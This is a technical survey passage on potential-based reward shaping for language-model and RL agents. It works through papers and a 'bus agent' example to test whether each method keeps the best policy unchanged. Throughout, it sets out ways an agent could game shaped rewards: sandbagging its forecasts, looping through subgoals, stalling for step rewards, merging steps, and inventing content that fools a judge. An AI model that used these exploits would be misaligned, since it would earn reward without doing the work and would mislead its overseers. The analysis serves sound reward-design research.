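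If the rubric changes only between attempts, each attempt has a single fixed potential, so no new problem arises. A change during an attempt can introduce an error. Suppose the full notes file scores 0.6 when the bus agent fills it, and a stricter rubric then lowers its score to 0.4. Under the rule above, the agent loses 0.6 when it submits. If the developer instead scores the file again with the new rubric, the agent loses only 0.4 and keeps 0.2 for having had a full file when the rubric changed. An agent with an empty file that scores 0.2 under both rubrics gains nothing from the change, so the error depends on the policy.

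Methods that store old steps and train on them again can make this mistake long after the attempt is over. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards. Suppose the old judge scored the empty and full files 0.2 and 0.6, and the new one scores them 0.3 and 0.9. If the developer recomputes both terms of every difference, filling the file earns 0.9 − 0.3 and submitting it subtracts 0.9, which is ordinary shaping under the new judge. If the developer updates only the score of the state the agent arrives in, filling the file earns 0.9 − 0.2 but submitting it subtracts only the old 0.6. The full file's score is then added as 0.9 and subtracted as 0.6, which leaves 0.3 too much. Müller and Kudenko recompute all the stored shaping rewards whenever they retrain their potential. This keeps the best policy the same, but the agent has to learn from rewards that keep changing, and the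 theorem doesn't cover how well it will learn from them.

Devlin and Kudenko also proved that when the potential Φ changes, adding it to the agent's initial Q estimates no longer has the same effect as shaping, because those estimates can't include later changes to Φ.

### Scores for actions and for the agent's own predictions

Many judges score the agent's latest action rather than its current state. The obvious way to use such a score is a potential that depends on both state and action, Φ(s, a), with a shaping reward of γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) shows how this can penalize the action it is meant to encourage. Suppose an expert gives a recommended action a potential of 1 and everything else 0. With γ = 1, taking the recommended action, followed by one with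 potential 0, earns a shaping reward of 0 − 1 = −1.

The sum still telescopes, but it leaves −Φ(s, a) for the first action, which the agent chooses. Suppose the bus agent has a full file. It can submit a report worth 1 now, or first make a needless revision and submit a report worth 0.9. The judge correctly scores submitting higher, at 0.8 against 0.3 for revising. With shaping, submitting now earns 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and revising first earns 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so the agent does better by revising, because shaping subtracts more from the action with the higher score.

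An agent that chooses actions by comparing their Q values can undo this by adding Φ(s, a) back before it compares them. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any reward into a potential of this kind, which the agent learns during training. They claimed that the agent has nothing to add back if the potential starts at 0. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed that the proof is wrong, because the agent has to add back the current potential, which is no longer 0 once learning has begun. They demonstrated this on a grid of four squares, with advice that rewarded moving away from the goal. The agent never settled on the shortest route, even when they made it explore more at the start. When the agent added back the correct term, it did settle on that route, but then good advice also slowed it down. They suggest leaving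 the reward alone and letting the advice influence the agent's choice of action directly, with a weight that falls to 0 before training ends.

Adding a term back is awkward for a language model because it samples its next turn instead of comparing Q values. It is simpler for the developer to use the action's score as the potential of the transcript that follows, since the transcript includes the action once the agent has taken it. Revising then earns 0.3 immediately and loses 0.3 at the next step. Apart from the starting potential, which both options share, revising first totals 0.9 and submitting now totals 1. The score of 0.8 for submitting is not used, because submitting ends the attempt and the final potential is 0.

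Forbes and colleagues propose a less restrictive method that lets the total extra reward depend on the agent's actions. It corrects the extra reward only as much as needed to keep a worse action from looking at least as good as the best one, or one of the best actions from looking worse. The method outperformed the plain bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, where the other safe methods had failed. But the exact version requires knowing the optimal values, and the practical version uses the agent's estimates of them. GRPO doesn't produce such estimates, because it compares whole attempts with one another.

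A developer could also use the agent's own forecasts instead of a judge. Suppose the bus agent writes down its chance of success before it starts and again after every turn, and the potential is its latest forecast. If the developer uses the first forecast as the potential of the starting state and sets the final potential to 0, the shaping rewards add up to minus the first forecast. An agent that opens with 0 instead of an honest 0.7 therefore gains 0.7 without doing any better work. If the developer forgets to set the final potential to 0, the agent can open with 0, finish with 1 and gain 1 point.

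The developer can fix this by giving the prompt a fixed potential of 0 and treating the first forecast as part of the first action. Every forecast then cancels, so honest and dishonest forecasts earn the same, and shaping gives the agent no reason to keep its forecasts accurate. Inaccurate forecasts are poor guidance. To encourage accuracy, the developer would need to add a separate reward for it, which would change the base reward.

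The developer could instead read the forecast from the model's internal probabilities, so that the agent doesn't write it. Every training update then changes both the potential and the policy. If an update lowers the model's forecast for the prompt, Φ(s₀) falls and the shaped return rises, even if the model's reports are no better. Bahrpeyma warns that a guarantee for such a potential applies to an enlarged task whose state includes the learner's parameters, and does not carry over to the original task.

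### Subgoals that change during an attempt

Long tasks invite criteria that change along the way. The judge might first score how well the bus agent is collecting costs, then how well it is writing. Hounwanou and colleagues handle this by making the current subgoal g part of the state, which is the right idea. Their shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

They claim that this preserves the best policies under any rule that chooses the next subgoal based on the state and the current subgoal. The claim is correct if the subgoal never changes, but the cancellation it depends on fails when the subgoal does change.

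Suppose the agent moves from s to s′ and the subgoal then changes from g to g′. The step into s′ added γΦ(s′, g), because the published algorithm computes the reward before it updates the subgoal. The next step subtracts Φ(s′, g′), which discounting multiplies by γ. The two scores belong to the same situation but to different subgoals, so each switch leaves behind

γ[Φ(s′, g) − Φ(s′, g′)]

A switch usually happens when the agent has completed the old subgoal and barely begun the new one. The first score is then high and the second low, so the leftover is a bonus for switching.

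Here is how much harm it can do. The bus agent has two subgoals, and the judge scores its progress on them as follows.

| Notes file | Subgoal 1: collect costs | Subgoal 2: write and submit |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.2 | 0 |
| Full | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The planner sets the first subgoal whenever the file is empty and the second whenever it is full. As before, the agent has ten steps, γ is 1, a submitted report earns 1 and every ending has a potential of 0. Filling the file earns 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, and submitting then earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The total is 1.5, although shaping should have given 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The extra 0.7 arises because the full file's potential drops from 1.0 to 0.3 when the subgoal switches, and the agent's reward doesn't include that drop. If the agent deletes its notes instead of submitting, it loses only 0.3, the planner returns to the first subgoal, and the agent can earn the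 0.8 again.

| Route | Base reward | Old subgoal in both terms | Each state with its own subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill, submit | 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Fill, delete, fill, submit | 1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Fill and delete four times, fill, submit | 1 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Fill and delete five times, run out of steps | 0 | 2.5 | −0.2 |

Hounwanou and colleagues assume no step limit and a γ below 1. Under those assumptions the result is worse, because the best policy never submits a report. With γ = 0.99, filling and deleting forever is worth about 24.8, while going straight to the report is worth about 1.5. The agent gains reward by repeating a loop, as the bicycle did by riding in circles, even though this reward looks potential-based.

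The last column of the table uses the corrected form:

F = γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g)

If the state is a pair (s, g), where g is the current subgoal, the 1999 theorem requires the developer to score the next state as (s′, g′), with the updated subgoal. Code that scores s′ with the old subgoal can be fixed by updating the subgoal before computing the shaping reward.

The corrected form preserves the best policy, but it can give little reward, or even a penalty, for completing a subgoal. Filling the file now earns only 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, because the score for the new subgoal replaces the score for the old one. If the full file scored 0 on the second subgoal, completing the first would earn −0.2. Okudo and Yamada avoid this by making the potential proportional to the number of subgoals achieved so far, which does not drop when a new subgoal begins. The two approaches can be combined by adding the score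 on the current subgoal to the number of completed subgoals. Filling the file then raises the potential from 0.2 to 1.3. Submitting subtracts the 1.3, and the total reward is still 0.8.

The paper's experiments could not have revealed the problem. The numerical check of the theorem has no subgoals. In the training pilot, Hounwanou and colleagues turned shaping off to save computation, and the agents never advanced from one subgoal to the next. With shaping on, each extra subgoal would give the agent another chance to collect the bonus under the published formula. On twenty grid puzzles, their planner produced an average of eight subgoals per plan, compared with about 3.6 in plans written by hand. The algorithm also replans at fixed intervals and when the agent has spent too long on one subgoal, so an agent could gain by stalling if the new subgoal tends to score lower than the old one.

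### Mistakes in the base reward

Even a correct potential cannot fix a wrong final mark. The bus report earned 0.725, with no credit for comparing the city with another. That criterion carries 0.3 of a total weight of 2.0, so if the final judge gives full credit to an invented comparison, the mark rises by 0.15, to 0.875.

Suppose a second, more careful judge supplies the potential and detects the invented comparison. It scores the honest draft 0.7 and the dishonest one 0.1. An agent that adds the invented comparison to its honest draft loses 0.6 on that turn. But when it submits, it gives back a potential of 0.1 instead of 0.7, so it recovers the 0.6. The dishonest report still earns 0.15 more than the honest one, as it would without the second judge. The second judge may delay the agent's discovery of the trick, but it cannot make honesty the better policy, because the shaping terms cancel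 whether or not the judge's scores are accurate.

Müller and Kudenko do not face this difficulty, since their base reward is 1 when the robot reaches its goal, regardless of the image model's output. A council report has no comparable check. Bahrpeyma notes that when a learned reward replaces the task's own reward, invariance with respect to the original task is undefined unless something explicitly connects the two. Revising the final judge's rubric during training also changes which policies shaping preserves. To stop rewarding invented comparisons, the developer has to change the final mark, for example by letting the more careful judge award it.

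## Small-scale experiments with language-model scores as the potential

In a grid world, researchers can work out the best route and count how often an agent reaches the goal, so they can tell whether a judge's mistakes have made the final policy worse. The agents in these experiments are small neural networks that move a figure through rooms or control a simulated robot, so they can raise a score only by changing where things are. A language-model agent can also affect its score by writing text that the judge reads. The experiments therefore test whether shaping still works when the judge makes mistakes on its own, but not when an agent learns to cause them.

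### A check with three states

Hounwanou and colleagues checked their theorem by direct calculation on a task with three states. Moving forward twice takes the agent from the first state through the second to the third, where the attempt ends with a reward of 1. The only other action gives a reward of −0.1 and returns the agent to the first state. With γ = 0.9, going straight to the end has a value of 0.90, the highest of any policy. They then added shaping from four potentials.

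| Potential | Value of going straight to the end |
|---|---|
| 0 in every state | 0.90 |
| 1 in every state | 0.71 |
| Sign reversed | 1.40 |
| Deliberately misleading, 10 to 20 times the size of the base reward | −5.05 |

Going straight to the end remained the best of the four non-random policies each time. But the second value, 0.71, shows that the final potential was not 0. The formula G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) gives 0.90 + 0.81 × 1 − 1 = 0.71 with a final potential of 1, but −0.10 with a final potential of 0.

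The omission did no harm with these four potentials, but it easily could with others. If the final state had a potential of −2, finishing would be worth 0.90 − 0.81 × 2 = −0.72, while moving back and forth between the first two states forever would be worth −0.47 (both before subtracting Φ(s₀)), so the best policy would never finish. The check also does not cover a change of subgoal, the case in which the published formula fails.

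### Turning rankings into scores

That check used no language model, but Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, used four to score states in three grid worlds. The agent had to pass through zero, one or two locked doors to reach a target. They first sampled thousands of pairs of consecutive states and asked a language model which state in each pair was closer to the goal. An example prompt in Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), *A Reward Analysis of Reinforcement Learning from Large Language Model Feedback*, describes the rooms, includes a worked answer that counts squares to the next passage, and ends with a question about whether a particular move helps the agent.

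A small network then learns a score σ for every state from these rankings. It treats the probability that state a ranks above state b as

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(σ(a) − σ(b)))

so equal scores mean a probability of one half. Suppose the language model ranks the same pair several times and puts a first in a share c of its answers. The training loss for that pair is

−c log p − (1 − c) log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = c. The best gap between the two scores is therefore log(c ÷ (1 − c)). If the answers split evenly, the gap is 0, and moving between the two states earns nothing. At 60% agreement the gap is 0.41 and at 90% it is 2.2. These figures treat the pair in isolation, whereas the network has to fit all the pairs at once.

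Lin (2025) extends this work in a master's thesis, *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, which contains a proof of the result for evenly split answers and maps of the learned scores that illustrate it. When all the rankings were correct, the scores rose smoothly along the route to the target. When the rankings in one area were split evenly, the scores were flat there but still rose elsewhere. When every ranking was split evenly, the whole map was flat.

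However, this protects the agent only from inconsistent mistakes. If a language model misreads the map the same way ten times, it produces a large gap in the wrong direction. Lin tested repeated rankings by flipping a fixed share of correct ones at random. At 60% accuracy in the world with two locked doors, the agent's average return was 0 with one ranking per pair and close to the best possible with ten. Extra rankings were bound to help because the errors were independent. The test with a real model, Mixtral, is more informative. In all four tasks that Lin tried, the agent learned faster and reached higher final rewards with five rankings per pair than with one, so at least some of Mixtral's errors must have varied between calls.

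### Score differences compared with direct scores

Lin and colleagues used the learned scores as rewards in two ways. At each step, the agent received either the score of its current state or the change in score since the previous step. In the grid worlds, both versions also subtracted a penalty for every step. The agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training method.

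The table gives the share of 1,000 pairs that each language model ranked correctly, followed by the share that the learned scores ordered correctly.

| Language model | No locked door | One locked door | Two locked doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100%, 100% | 98%, 98% | 99%, 99% |
| Llama-3 70B | 93%, 98% | 89%, 97% | 90%, 96% |
| Mixtral | 76%, 89% | 65%, 74% | 60%, 66% |
| Llama-3 8B | 69%, 77% | 54%, 55% | 58%, 66% |

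The learned scores were usually more accurate than the rankings they were trained on, probably because correct rankings of similar states outweighed isolated errors. With rankings from GPT-4 or the larger Llama model, agents trained on score differences learned fastest and finished with the highest rewards. With a single ranking per pair from Mixtral or the smaller Llama model, agents failed to learn the worlds with locked doors from either kind of reward.

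Using scores directly as rewards has the same problem as rewarding the bus agent for its current draft on every turn. Suppose a square next to the target scores 2 and each step carries a penalty of 1. An agent that receives the score directly gains 1 per step by standing there, so it does best never to finish. An agent that receives the difference in scores loses 1 per step by standing there. A larger penalty would stop the first agent from waiting, but choosing the right size takes trial and error. In the world with one locked door, Lin tried penalties from 1 to 1.8. They had little effect on agents trained on score differences, but many of these penalties prevented agents trained on direct scores from learning the task.

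The exception was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling. Direct scores worked better there when Mixtral or the smaller Llama model did the ranking. Lin suggests that the prompt, which asked the models to compare speeds, led the weaker ones to favor moving faster over moving forward. Direct scores may also have helped because they reward speed at every step, which is closer to the task than rewarding changes in speed, as score differences do. But score differences did slightly better in Hopper with the two stronger models, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

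None of these runs tests the theorem, because there is no base reward to preserve. With γ = 1, true potential-based shaping on its own would give every policy the same return, −Φ(s₀), so the agent would have nothing to learn. Lin's agents could learn because the last state kept its score. Apart from the step penalty, their rewards added up to the last state's score minus the first state's, so a state with a mistakenly high score could become the goal. Müller and Kudenko similarly object that the method can teach suboptimal policies.

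Lin also applied the method to teams, with a separate score for each agent. In one task, two agents had to press two switches to open a door. With four rankings per pair at 80% accuracy, the team reached the best possible return. However, an agent that stood still received a reward of 0 even if a teammate's move had changed its score, so the score differences no longer cancelled out. An agent could gain by standing still whenever its score was about to fall. Lin reports no such behaviour, but a longer or harder task would give agents more chances to discover it.

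### Images as states, with the goal reward kept

Müller and Kudenko's experiments come much closer to the theorem because they keep a base reward for completing the task. After an initial period without guidance, they collected 20 new comparisons from the vision-language model every 4,000 steps and used them to update a score r(s), trained in the same way as Lin's. The potential is

Φ(s) = 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^−r(s))

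and 0 in terminal states. They tested the method on four tasks in Meta-World, where a simulated arm opens a door, drawer or window or presses a button, and on three in a simulated kitchen full of distracting objects. The judges were small enough to run on one graphics processor, with 16 billion parameters for Meta-World and 8 billion for the kitchen.

They measured the judges' accuracy on 10,000 comparisons per task. Always choosing the first image would have been right 49.5% of the time, while the judge was right 59% of the time for the button and 55% for the window. Even so, all five runs with shaping on each of these two tasks approached the best policy within the first 200,000 of a million steps, while many runs with only the goal reward never reached the goal. For the door and drawer, the judge did no better than chance and shaping helped only slightly. For the kitchen, 60% to 75% of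 the judge's labels were correct and shaping also helped, though learning was slower and less reliable than in Meta-World.

Many of the judge's errors came from the order of the images. In all four Meta-World tasks, it chose the second image at least 80% of the time. The images in each training pair were in random order, so this bias favored each image about equally often. It therefore moved the scores closer together instead of favoring a wrong state, by the argument about evenly split rankings.

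The best evidence here for using scores as a potential is the comparison with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses learned scores directly as rewards. Müller and Kudenko added those scores to the same goal reward. The two methods performed similarly on the window and the microwave, but direct scores interfered with learning to press the button, turn on a burner and flip a light switch. For the button, shaping led to the best policy faster than a hand-designed reward that used exact positions, which the robot could not otherwise see.

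Müller and Kudenko also replaced the judge with a program that gave a chosen share of correct answers, and trained 20 agents at each accuracy level to open the door. With every answer wrong, the agents tended to start out worse than agents with only the goal reward, but they still learned the task and eventually did better. Accuracy clearly helped once about 60% of the answers were correct. These results support the claim that wrong scores mainly slow learning. But the eventual advantage of agents given only wrong answers complicates the other results, because a potential that points away from the goal should not speed up learning. Müller and Kudenko suggest that it may increase exploration. If so, part of the gain in the other tasks may come from extra exploration rather than from information in the judge's scores.

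### Rewards written as code

Language models can also write a reward function directly, instead of a potential. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write such functions for nine grid worlds and four simulated control tasks. Two kinds of failure recurred. In the first, small rewards for individual steps outweighed the reward for finishing. One function for DoorKey-8×8, where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. In the second, the function got details of the environment wrong, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. More rarely, the added rewards were too small to guide the agent.

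They tried to repair these functions by training an agent briefly, measuring its reward and success rate, and sending the results back to the language model with a diagnosis. The model could revise its function up to three times. The table shows success rates after full training, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | No added reward | First function | Revised function | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
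| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did better without a model-written function. The gains in the first two rows are large, but further tests suggest that much of them came from warning the model about common mistakes. When Wang and colleagues sent only the numbers back to the model, success rates fell to 68.6% in DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% in KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of mistakes to avoid, without diagnosing the particular function, raised the success rates to 87.6% and 70.7%.

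In a stricter comparison, the model received the list and a full description of the environment before writing its first function. After revision, Haiku's result rose from 79.2% to 94.6% in DoorKey-8×8 but fell from 52.1% to 46.5% in KeyCorridor. Across three language models and two tasks, none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Wang and colleagues did not try using the faulty functions as potentials. In theory, doing so would have removed the incentive to walk in circles and prevented misreadings of the environment from changing the best policy.

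Their diagnosis also depends on a separate measure of success. A reward-hacking warning appears when the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time. The simulated running and hopping tasks have no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always 0. The warning therefore appeared after every trial, and the language model removed parts of the reward that had been helping.

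## Step-by-step rubric rewards for agents, tested against the theorem

Failed attempts often contain useful work. *TRCA* reports that when a model with 1.5 billion parameters began training on long tasks, 96.5% of its attempts failed, and 85.6% of its groups of attempts contained no success. But 72.2% of the actions in the failed attempts gave a useful signal, such as a valid command or progress on the task. Several systems published in 2026 try to use this information by scoring individual steps.

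A simple test of a step-by-step rubric reward system is to add up the extra rewards over a whole attempt. If the shaping is potential-based, with γ = 1 and a final potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀) for every attempt at the same task. If the total depends on what the agent did, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Most of these systems also rescale rewards within a group of attempts, as GRPO does. Rescaling has its own effects, so the test is clearest when the rewards are added up beforehand.

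### Rewards for each criterion a step meets

*TRCA* judges every step by fifteen yes-or-no rules. Five test whether the agent has found relevant evidence, five whether it has carried out a required operation, and five whether its action was invalid. A language model writes the rules once for each benchmark, before training. During training, ordinary code checks them against what the environment reports, so the agent can't use persuasive text to sway a judge.

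The reward for a step has two parts:

r = (1 − λ) × r_local + λ × (Φ_now − Φ_before)

The local part adds reward for every evidence or execution rule the step satisfies and subtracts reward for every invalid-action rule it triggers. In the second part, Φ is the total value of the evidence and execution rules satisfied so far, so each rule adds reward only once per attempt. λ is 0.8. Each of the three categories has a fixed total value, split equally among its five rules.

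Suppose each budget is 0.5, so that one rule is worth 0.1. An agent in a simulated kitchen then earns the following.

| Step | Local part | Change in Φ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks in a cupboard and sees the apple | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Takes the apple | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Repeats the earlier observation | 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Types a malformed command | −0.1 | 0 | −0.02 |

The second part is a difference of potentials, but Φ does not return to 0 at the end. Without discounting, this part adds 0.8 times the final Φ to an attempt's total reward. With these budgets it adds at most 0.8, and success adds 1, so this part alone can't make a failed attempt score higher than a successful one. It can still change which policy is best. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time and satisfies every rule would average 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, while one that succeeds 90% of the time and satisfies half the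 rules would average 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3.

The local part has no such limit, because the agent can collect it repeatedly. Training uses γ = 0.95. Suppose the agent could finish now with a 30% chance of success, which is worth 0.30. If it first repeats an observation for 0.02, it gets 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.305, so stalling is slightly better. Some of the invalid-action rules penalize repeated actions that have no effect, which may remove part of this incentive. But in the paper's worked example, a repeated observation earns the local reward and no penalty.

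On WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a success rate of 78.4%, compared with 75.5% for GraphGPO, the best competing method, and 71.4% for ordinary GRPO. On ALFWorld, the lead over GraphGPO was only 0.3 points, well within the variation between three training runs.

Such scores can't establish invariance, because the theorem concerns the best possible policy, which a benchmark doesn't measure. In one control, setting λ to 1 removed the local part and its repeated rewards, and success on ALFWorld fell from 92.0% to 88.3%. The part that departs furthest from the theorem therefore helped in practice. This may be because it also contains the penalties for invalid actions, or because an imperfect agent can learn faster from a reward whose best policy is slightly wrong.

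### Rubrics for the steps of a solution

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, apply a similar idea to mathematics, where the steps are numbered parts of one written solution. They first checked how often a single reward for the whole response would be wrong for its individual steps. In 1,000 solutions by an eight-billion-parameter model, 18.2% of the steps in those with correct answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in those with wrong answers were correct.

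Each problem has its own rubric, averaging about seven and a half items. GPT-5 wrote the items by comparing correct and flawed solutions. They describe standard steps, known errors, or optional insights, such as a second way to derive the result. During training, a smaller language model decides which items a solution satisfies and which step each satisfied item belongs to. Standard steps have a budget of 0.8, errors −1.0 and insights 1.0, with each budget again divided equally among the items in its category.

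The method then compares step 1 with step 1 of the other attempts, step 2 with step 2, and so on. Every token in step k of attempt i receives

advantage = outcome advantage of attempt i + (rubric score of step k − mean for step k) ÷ standard deviation for step k

The outcome advantage comes from the final answer and a small reward for correct formatting.

The rubric total varies between attempts. If a rubric has one item for an optional insight, satisfying it adds 1.0 before rescaling, while a correct answer adds 0.9. Xie and colleagues give credit for the insight even when the final answer is wrong, because the insight may still be sound. They argue that calculating the outcome and rubric advantages separately stops an attempt from gaming the rubric to inflate its overall advantage. Separate calculation keeps rubric scores out of the average used for the outcome, but the rubric term is still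 added afterwards, so a step that fools the judge still gets a higher advantage.

They also prove that their method gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient (the direction in which to change the model) of the combined objective, which includes the rubric reward. The proof does not show whether the best policy for that objective is also best for correct answers.

The experiment has a strong control in Gunjal and colleagues' earlier approach, which used the same rubrics, judge and training data but gave one rubric score to the whole response. With the eight-billion-parameter model, the average across six mathematics benchmarks was 67.26% when training on outcomes alone, 68.96% when scoring whole responses, and 72.53% when scoring individual steps. Most of the gain over outcome-only training therefore came from assigning the scores to steps.

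Xie and colleagues also report less looping with step scores, where a model keeps revising its work without settling on an answer. The rate was 26.5% with step scores and 48.1% with whole-response scores. The untrained model already looped 56.8% of the time by their definition, so whole-response scores did not create the problem. But phrases like "wait, no" rose from 0.9 per response to 25.4 with whole-response scores and 14.8 with step scores.

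A failed version of the method shows how a step reward can do harm. Without the comparison between attempts, the model learned to put its whole solution into "Step 1", and its average score fell to 56.76%. Merging the steps raises the reward each token receives. Suppose a solution has 500 tokens and satisfies five standard items worth 0.16 each. If it has five steps of 100 tokens with one item per step, every token receives 0.16. If the same solution is written as one step, every token receives all five rewards, or 0.80, so the training signal is five times as strong.

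### Step scores that should add up to the outcome

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARCO*, come closer to invariance by training the judge so that its step scores add up to the final result. Their agent answers questions that need several searches, such as when the university that employed a certain professor was founded. After each action, a second language model writes three criteria for that action and scores each from −1 to 1. The average is the step's reward, sₜ. The second model keeps learning alongside the agent, by reducing

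(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T − R)²

where R is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Another term keeps the written criteria close to their original style, since the model might otherwise turn them into meaningless text that happens to produce convenient scores.

If the step scores always added up to exactly 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the method would not change the best policy. Suppose two good searches score 0.3 and 0.4. A correct answer must then score 0.3 and a wrong answer −0.7. The last step subtracts the scores already given, as with the running-total potential when its final value is 0.

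In practice the sum is only approximately right. If it were within 0.1 of the true result on every attempt, the best policy under the step scores could be at most 0.2 worse than the true best, because the scores could overrate the first by 0.1 and underrate the second by 0.1. Training doesn't guarantee such a limit, because it reduces the average error on the current agent's attempts, and the agent may later make attempts on which the error is larger.

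The last score is also limited in accuracy, because the scoring model has to estimate whether R will be 1 from the question, the searches and the proposed answer, without access to the correct answer. After the first few rounds of training, the agent learns only from the step scores, so the true outcome affects it only through the scoring model. A wrong answer that looks well supported can therefore get too high a score until further training corrects the scoring model.

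Tian and colleagues tested their method with two agent models on three question sets, and it gave the most exactly correct answers in all six combinations. It beat the best competitor by 0.8 to 2.8 percentage points, or 4 to 14 answers on each 500-question test, so the consistency is more convincing than any single margin. On HotpotQA, whose questions each need two facts, the larger agent scored 42.8%. It scored 39.8% when the judge gave only a number, without written criteria, and 38.0% when the judge used the same three criteria for every step. These controls support writing new criteria for each step, but they don't test how closely the step scores add up to the outcome.

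### Differences that omit part of the attempt

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, use a difference of potentials without any LLM judge. Their agent answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. Training pauses it before it uses the tool and asks for an answer, then asks again after it has seen the result and thought about it. A program marks each answer +1 if it is correct, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if there is none. The value of using the tool is

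Δ = mark after − mark before

If the agent uses the tool several times, Δ compares the answer before the first use with the answer after the last, so the agent can't earn the same improvement repeatedly.

Feng and colleagues state the 1999 theorem, including the condition that the final potential is 0, and call it "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee" for their method. That caution is justified, because *TACO* rewards only the change in potential from the end of the agent's first stretch of reasoning to the last mark. Proper shaping would also reward the change during that first stretch and subtract the last mark when the attempt ends.

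The missing pieces create an odd incentive. Training gives Δ a weight of 0.15 when it is positive and 0 when it is negative. The totals below leave out formatting rewards and rescaling.

| Answer before the tool | Answer after the tool | Final mark | Δ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 | −2 | −1.0 |

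An agent that already knows the answer gets 1.0, but it gets 1.3 if it first reasons badly, gives a wrong answer and then corrects it with the tool. The reward for Δ also applies to the text written before the tool call, so training can reinforce the bad reasoning. Feng and colleagues prove that an agent can't gain by writing its final answer early, since that raises both marks equally. Their proof doesn't cover an agent that lowers only the first mark, which is the same loophole as opening with an unduly low forecast of its own success.

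The agent's behaviour so far suggests restraint. Its responses shortened from about 720 to 640 tokens during training, and it was faster than competing agents on all five benchmarks where Feng and colleagues measured speed. It averaged 68.1% across twelve benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best comparable agent. The most useful control rewards the sum of the two marks instead of their difference. This lowered the average on five benchmarks from 72.0% to 67.5%. The agent's training reward also rose quickly and then stalled, ending below that of ordinary GRPO. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the agent writing answers early, which the sum rewards twice.

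### Averages over other attempts as the potential

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PGPO*, also use no judge. They collect several attempts at a task and find moments when different attempts show exactly the same observation. The potential of an observation is the average later return of the attempts that reached it. Each action then receives

δ = Φ(next observation) − Φ(current observation)

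and the last action receives the final reward minus Φ(current observation).

Suppose an agent has to put a hot mug in a cabinet. Its average return is 0.25 from the start, 0.50 once it stands at the closed cabinet, and 0.75 once it has opened the cabinet.

| Action | Failed attempt | Successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the cabinet | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Open the cabinet | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Last action | 0 − 0.75 = −0.75 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 |
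| Total | −0.25 | 0.75 |

The first two actions get credit even in the failed attempt, because they led to useful states in other attempts. Each total also equals the final reward minus the starting potential of 0.25, as the theorem requires.

But Zheng and colleagues don't train on these totals, and they explicitly don't claim invariance. They compare each action's δ with those of other actions taken at the same observation, and rescale it. They then add it to another advantage, based on the attempt's own later return, with a weight that falls as more attempts at the task succeed. An action's δ would be a sound estimate of its advantage if Φ were the true expected return. But Φ is averaged over attempts that share an observation, and the average can be wrong because the same observation can hide different situations. Suppose half the agents at the closed cabinet carry a hot mug and succeed,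 and half carry a cold one and fail. The potential is 0.5 for both groups, so an agent gets credit for bringing a cold mug to the cabinet. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that matching by observation can fail when observations leave out part of the situation.

With the smaller of two models, *PGPO* succeeded on 75.0% of WebShop tasks, against 71.5% for HGPO, the strongest earlier method. HGPO did better on new kinds of ALFWorld tasks, with 90.2% against 88.7%. On familiar ALFWorld tasks, the potential term alone gave 80.3% and the other advantage alone gave 89.7%. Adding the potential term to the other advantage with equal weight lowered the success rate to 87.6%. The combination reached 93.0% only with the changing weight.

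### A theorem about the score of a finished response

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, make a stronger claim. They trained a model to score a complete chain of reasoning for qualities such as clear structure and lack of repetition, using only chains that led to correct answers. During training, the reward for a response is

r = v × (1 − α + α × q)

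where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the quality score squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, and α is 0.2. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1.

Their theorem states that this reward preserves the set of policies that are optimal for v alone. As worded, this is too strong, because the method adds −0.2 × v × (1 − q) to v, and that term depends on the finished response. Different endings therefore have different final potentials, which violates the shaping theorem's terminal condition. If two correct responses to a question have quality scores of 0.5 and 0.9, they earn 0.90 and 0.98. A policy that always gives the first is as good as one that always gives the second under the original reward, but only the second can be optimal under the new one.

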